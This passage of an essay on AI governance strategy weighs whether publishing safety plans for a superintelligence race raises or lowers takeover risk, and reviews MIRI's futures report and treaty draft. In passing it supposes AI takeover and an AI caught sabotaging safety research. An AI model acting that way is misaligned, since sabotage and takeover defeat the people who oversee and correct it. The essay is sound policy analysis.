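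The formula can be rearranged to give the smallest cut in risk that justifies a given harm. The plan in an earlier example raised the chance of a race by half a percentage point, so it would have to cut takeover risk in a race by about 0.7 percentage points to make up for that. A good plan for a company that will spend three months on safety could plausibly do this, but a plan for ten employees with 0.3% of the computing power might not.

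The formula slightly understates the plans' benefits because it counts only those that occur in a race. Methods for controlling untrustworthy AIs would also help during a slowdown. If they cut the risk by two points there, the break-even point in the first row rises from 4.0 to 5.4.

A plan for a bad world is worth less when similar plans already exist. Suppose the first plan for a race cuts risk by five points, each later plan cuts it by half as much as the one before, and each makes a race one point likelier. The first three are worth publishing, but the fourth isn't. Hobbhahn's post was one of the first detailed public plans, so the case for publishing it is stronger than the case for publishing another like it.

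### Why a small audience is a weak defence

A plan that few people read does less harm, but it is also less likely to make a company safer. This weakens the defense, sometimes offered, that hardly anyone reads these plans. If the audience halves, δ and ε both roughly halve, so the ratio between them barely changes. For small effects, that ratio determines whether a plan does net good or net harm, while the number of readers affects only how much. With a 50% chance of a race and Greenblatt's two risks, a plan does net harm if it makes a race more than about 0.74 percentage points likelier for every point it takes off the risk in a race.

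The defence of publishing such a plan is stronger if its benefit and its harm depend on different readers. A technique for catching a misbehaving AI is useful to perhaps a few hundred people at a few companies. Officials, journalists, investors and voters shape public expectations of a race, and almost none of them will use the technique.

As an invented example, suppose a memo to 200 safety staff cuts the risk from a race by 4.5 points but makes a race 0.5 points more likely. Publishing everything in the memo as a popular essay cuts the risk from a race by 5 points but makes a race 4.5 points more likely. The memo lowers overall risk by 1.9 points, while the essay raises it by 0.3, because nearly all the benefit comes from the 200 staff and the wider audience mostly makes a race more likely.

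Such a planner could write for a technical audience and leave out the dramatic scenario, or circulate the plan privately. But if the plan is private, outsiders can't criticise or improve it. The exception also doesn't apply if the harm comes through the same insiders as the benefit. For example, a memo that shows 200 people how to monitor an AI could also lead them to stop asking for a delay.

By contrast, few of the million or so visitors to the popular scenario *AI 2027* could apply a safety technique. δ is therefore close to zero, and publishing such a scenario is justified only if it makes a race less likely.

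### Small changes to the writing

A plan that would make a race five percentage points more likely fails the test in the table's first row. If better writing reduced the increase to three, the plan would pass with the same safety measures. Nobody has measured how much difference the writing makes, but several of the possible changes take only a few sentences.

The easiest precaution for a plan that assumes a race is to state the race as a condition, preferably with a probability attached. Barnett and Scher (2025), who work on governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, do this unusually firmly in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. One of the four futures they examine is an American national project that races to build superintelligence and take control of AI development worldwide. They offer research questions that would make this "very unsafe project marginally safer", because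 other people are promoting it. But they also call it and two of their other futures "reckless and dangerous", and write in bold type that they don't endorse them. Someone who reads that page is unlikely to mistake this for a recommendation, but people summarizing the paper could still leave out the condition, as people retelling *AI 2027* left out its disclaimer.

People summarizing a plan may be more likely to repeat the remaining risk if it is a number, since "a 75% chance of takeover" fits in a headline. Some experimental evidence also supports giving a number. Telling people how little a painless climate policy would achieve stopped it from reducing support for a carbon tax. Ideally, a planner would estimate the risk both with and without the plan. Shlegeris defended his plan by arguing that companies would otherwise probably do something even riskier, and readers can't judge that claim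 without both numbers. Barnett and Scher rate their risks only as low, medium or high. These ratings honestly reflect their uncertainty, but "high" could mean 20% to one reader and 90% to another.

Planners can also say when the company should stop following the plan. Barnett and Scher consider how a national project would realise that its own strategy had become too dangerous to be one of the most important questions. A plan for a company could name a trigger, such as catching an AI sabotaging safety research, and say whom the company should tell and what it should shut down. This changes the advice as well as the tone, because the plan no longer assumes that the company will carry on whatever it finds. The stopping point is also the easiest part of the plan for a company to delete. Anthropic's promise to pause lasted less than two and a half years, so a stopping point is much more useful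 if outsiders can see when the company reaches it.

The last of these changes is to add a policy demand. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that there isn't enough political will to halt AI development now, so they mainly ask for an "off switch", meaning the technology, laws and institutions the world would need to shut down dangerous AI projects if it decided to. This demand suits a plan for a race particularly well, because a planner who is sure that nobody will stop this year can still ask governments to make stopping possible without contradicting the rest of the plan.

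A demand also needs somebody to press it. After releasing *AI 2040*, AI Futures Project published tentative proposals for domestic regulation in August 2026 and a one-page policy summary in September. Hamamoto adds that Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee at the end of that month. A paragraph about regulation at the end of a technical post would probably have much less effect if nobody followed it up.

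### Covering several futures at once

The earlier call for breadth-first plans is mainly an argument about probability. In a depth-first plan, each step relies on the one before. Google's April 2025 safety plan relies on at least eight conditions. If each were 90% likely and independent of the others, there would be only a 43% chance that all eight held. A breadth-first plan has alternatives, so one measure still works when the assumption behind another fails. If three independent measures each have a 50% chance of working, there is an 88% chance that at least one does.

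Google's plan has some breadth of its own, because the company tries to stop its models from pursuing the wrong goals and separately tries to limit the damage if they do. But the two defences aren't independent, since a company in enough of a hurry might neglect both. To protect against a shortage of political will, a plan has to cover different political futures, as Barnett and Scher's report does, and not just different technical methods.

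Their ratings of the four futures are:

| Future | Losing control of AI | Misuse | War | Lasting bad government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries build an off switch, then halt advanced AI together | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| The US government races to build superintelligence | High | Low | High | High |
| Private companies carry on with little regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Countries hold one another back by threatening sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

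Private development with little regulation is the scenario closest to a race. Barnett and Scher doubt that it can last, because they expect governments to take more control once AI matters to their armies and economies. They therefore ask both how to make that world safer and how to get out of it. A specialist in protecting AI models from theft will find questions to work on in their research, alongside questions about moving to an off switch.

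Covering several futures can also make a plan more useful by drawing attention to work that helps in more than one of them. For example, Barnett and Scher list better protection for the secrets behind AI training as helpful in all four futures.

Breadth has drawbacks. Their report contains about 400 research questions, and many are still a step or two away from being projects. A safety team with three months would get more use out of Hobbhahn's post, and those who call for breadth-first plans accept that the field needs depth-first plans too. A broad report can also draw interest to the futures it warns against. One of the priority questions is how an American national project could turn its AI into a decisive advantage over every other country, and an official who wants such a project could work on that question and ignore the others.

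*A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* takes another approach to avoid committing to one future. It contrasts a playbook with a plan, on the grounds that a plan suggests people will fail unless they achieve several unlikely things. Its author thinks there is a fair chance of avoiding takeover even if the field stays small, and so collects measures that would improve those odds. A playbook doesn't have to tell readers that the race will continue, so they are less likely to absorb that assumption by accident. But the author's optimism could make a law seem less necessary.

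### Planning only for restraint

If plans for a race are risky to publish, researchers could write only about how to stop one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the same institute, is the most detailed plan of that kind. It contains the full text of a treaty, led by the United States and China, that could hold back superintelligence for decades.

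The treaty limits the number of arithmetic operations that a company may use to train a model:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ | Nobody may train the model |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | The company needs approval, and officials monitor the training |
| Fewer than 10²² | No approval or monitoring |

These limits are strict enough that nobody could train another model on the scale of DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, although people could keep using existing AI systems. Governments would find the world's AI chips, track new ones from the factory and check what their owners do with them. They would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence and enforce the ban partly through interviews and whistleblowers.

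Scher and colleagues think the treaty would work if governments adopted it today, but say the political will doesn't exist. They accept that it would give up some of AI's benefits, surrender America's lead and create some openings for authoritarian governments. They published the treaty so that negotiators would have something ready when world leaders become alarmed, and included a version that governments could adopt in stages.

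A treaty draft helps most if political will rises suddenly, while a plan for a race helps most if that never happens. Under the assumptions in the first row of the earlier table, and ignoring any harm from the race plan, the draft has to lower the chance of a race by 3.7 percentage points to do as much good as the race plan. With the 28% risk that Lifland gives the slowdown, it has to lower that chance by 5.3 points. A single persuasive draft could do that in the right crisis, but only if someone uses it.

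If no agreement comes and nobody has planned for a race, the world loses the whole five-point cut in takeover risk. That loss is justified only if the race plan would have failed the break-even test. Someone who thinks it would have passed should want both documents, unless the same few people can write only one.

The treaty also becomes less effective the longer governments wait. Better algorithms will let companies train more capable models with the same number of operations, so a limit that is safe today may be too high in five years. Chips may spread to places where inspectors can't find them. If the whole field planned only for restraint, it would be relying on governments to act soon.

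Even Scher and Barnett, who both worked on the treaty, haven't made that bet. Six months before it, they published their questions about making a national race less dangerous. Their preference hasn't changed since, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) repeats that only an off switch, probably followed by a halt, avoids an unacceptable risk of catastrophe.

An agreement can also collapse after it is signed. Astral Codex Ten's introduction to *AI 2040* gives two precedents. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. The START treaties between Washington and Moscow held for decades, but the last one was suspended in 2023 because of tensions over Ukraine and expired in 2026. If an AI treaty broke down after eight years, companies could be racing again with far more capable systems, and their safety staff would need a plan for that race within weeks.
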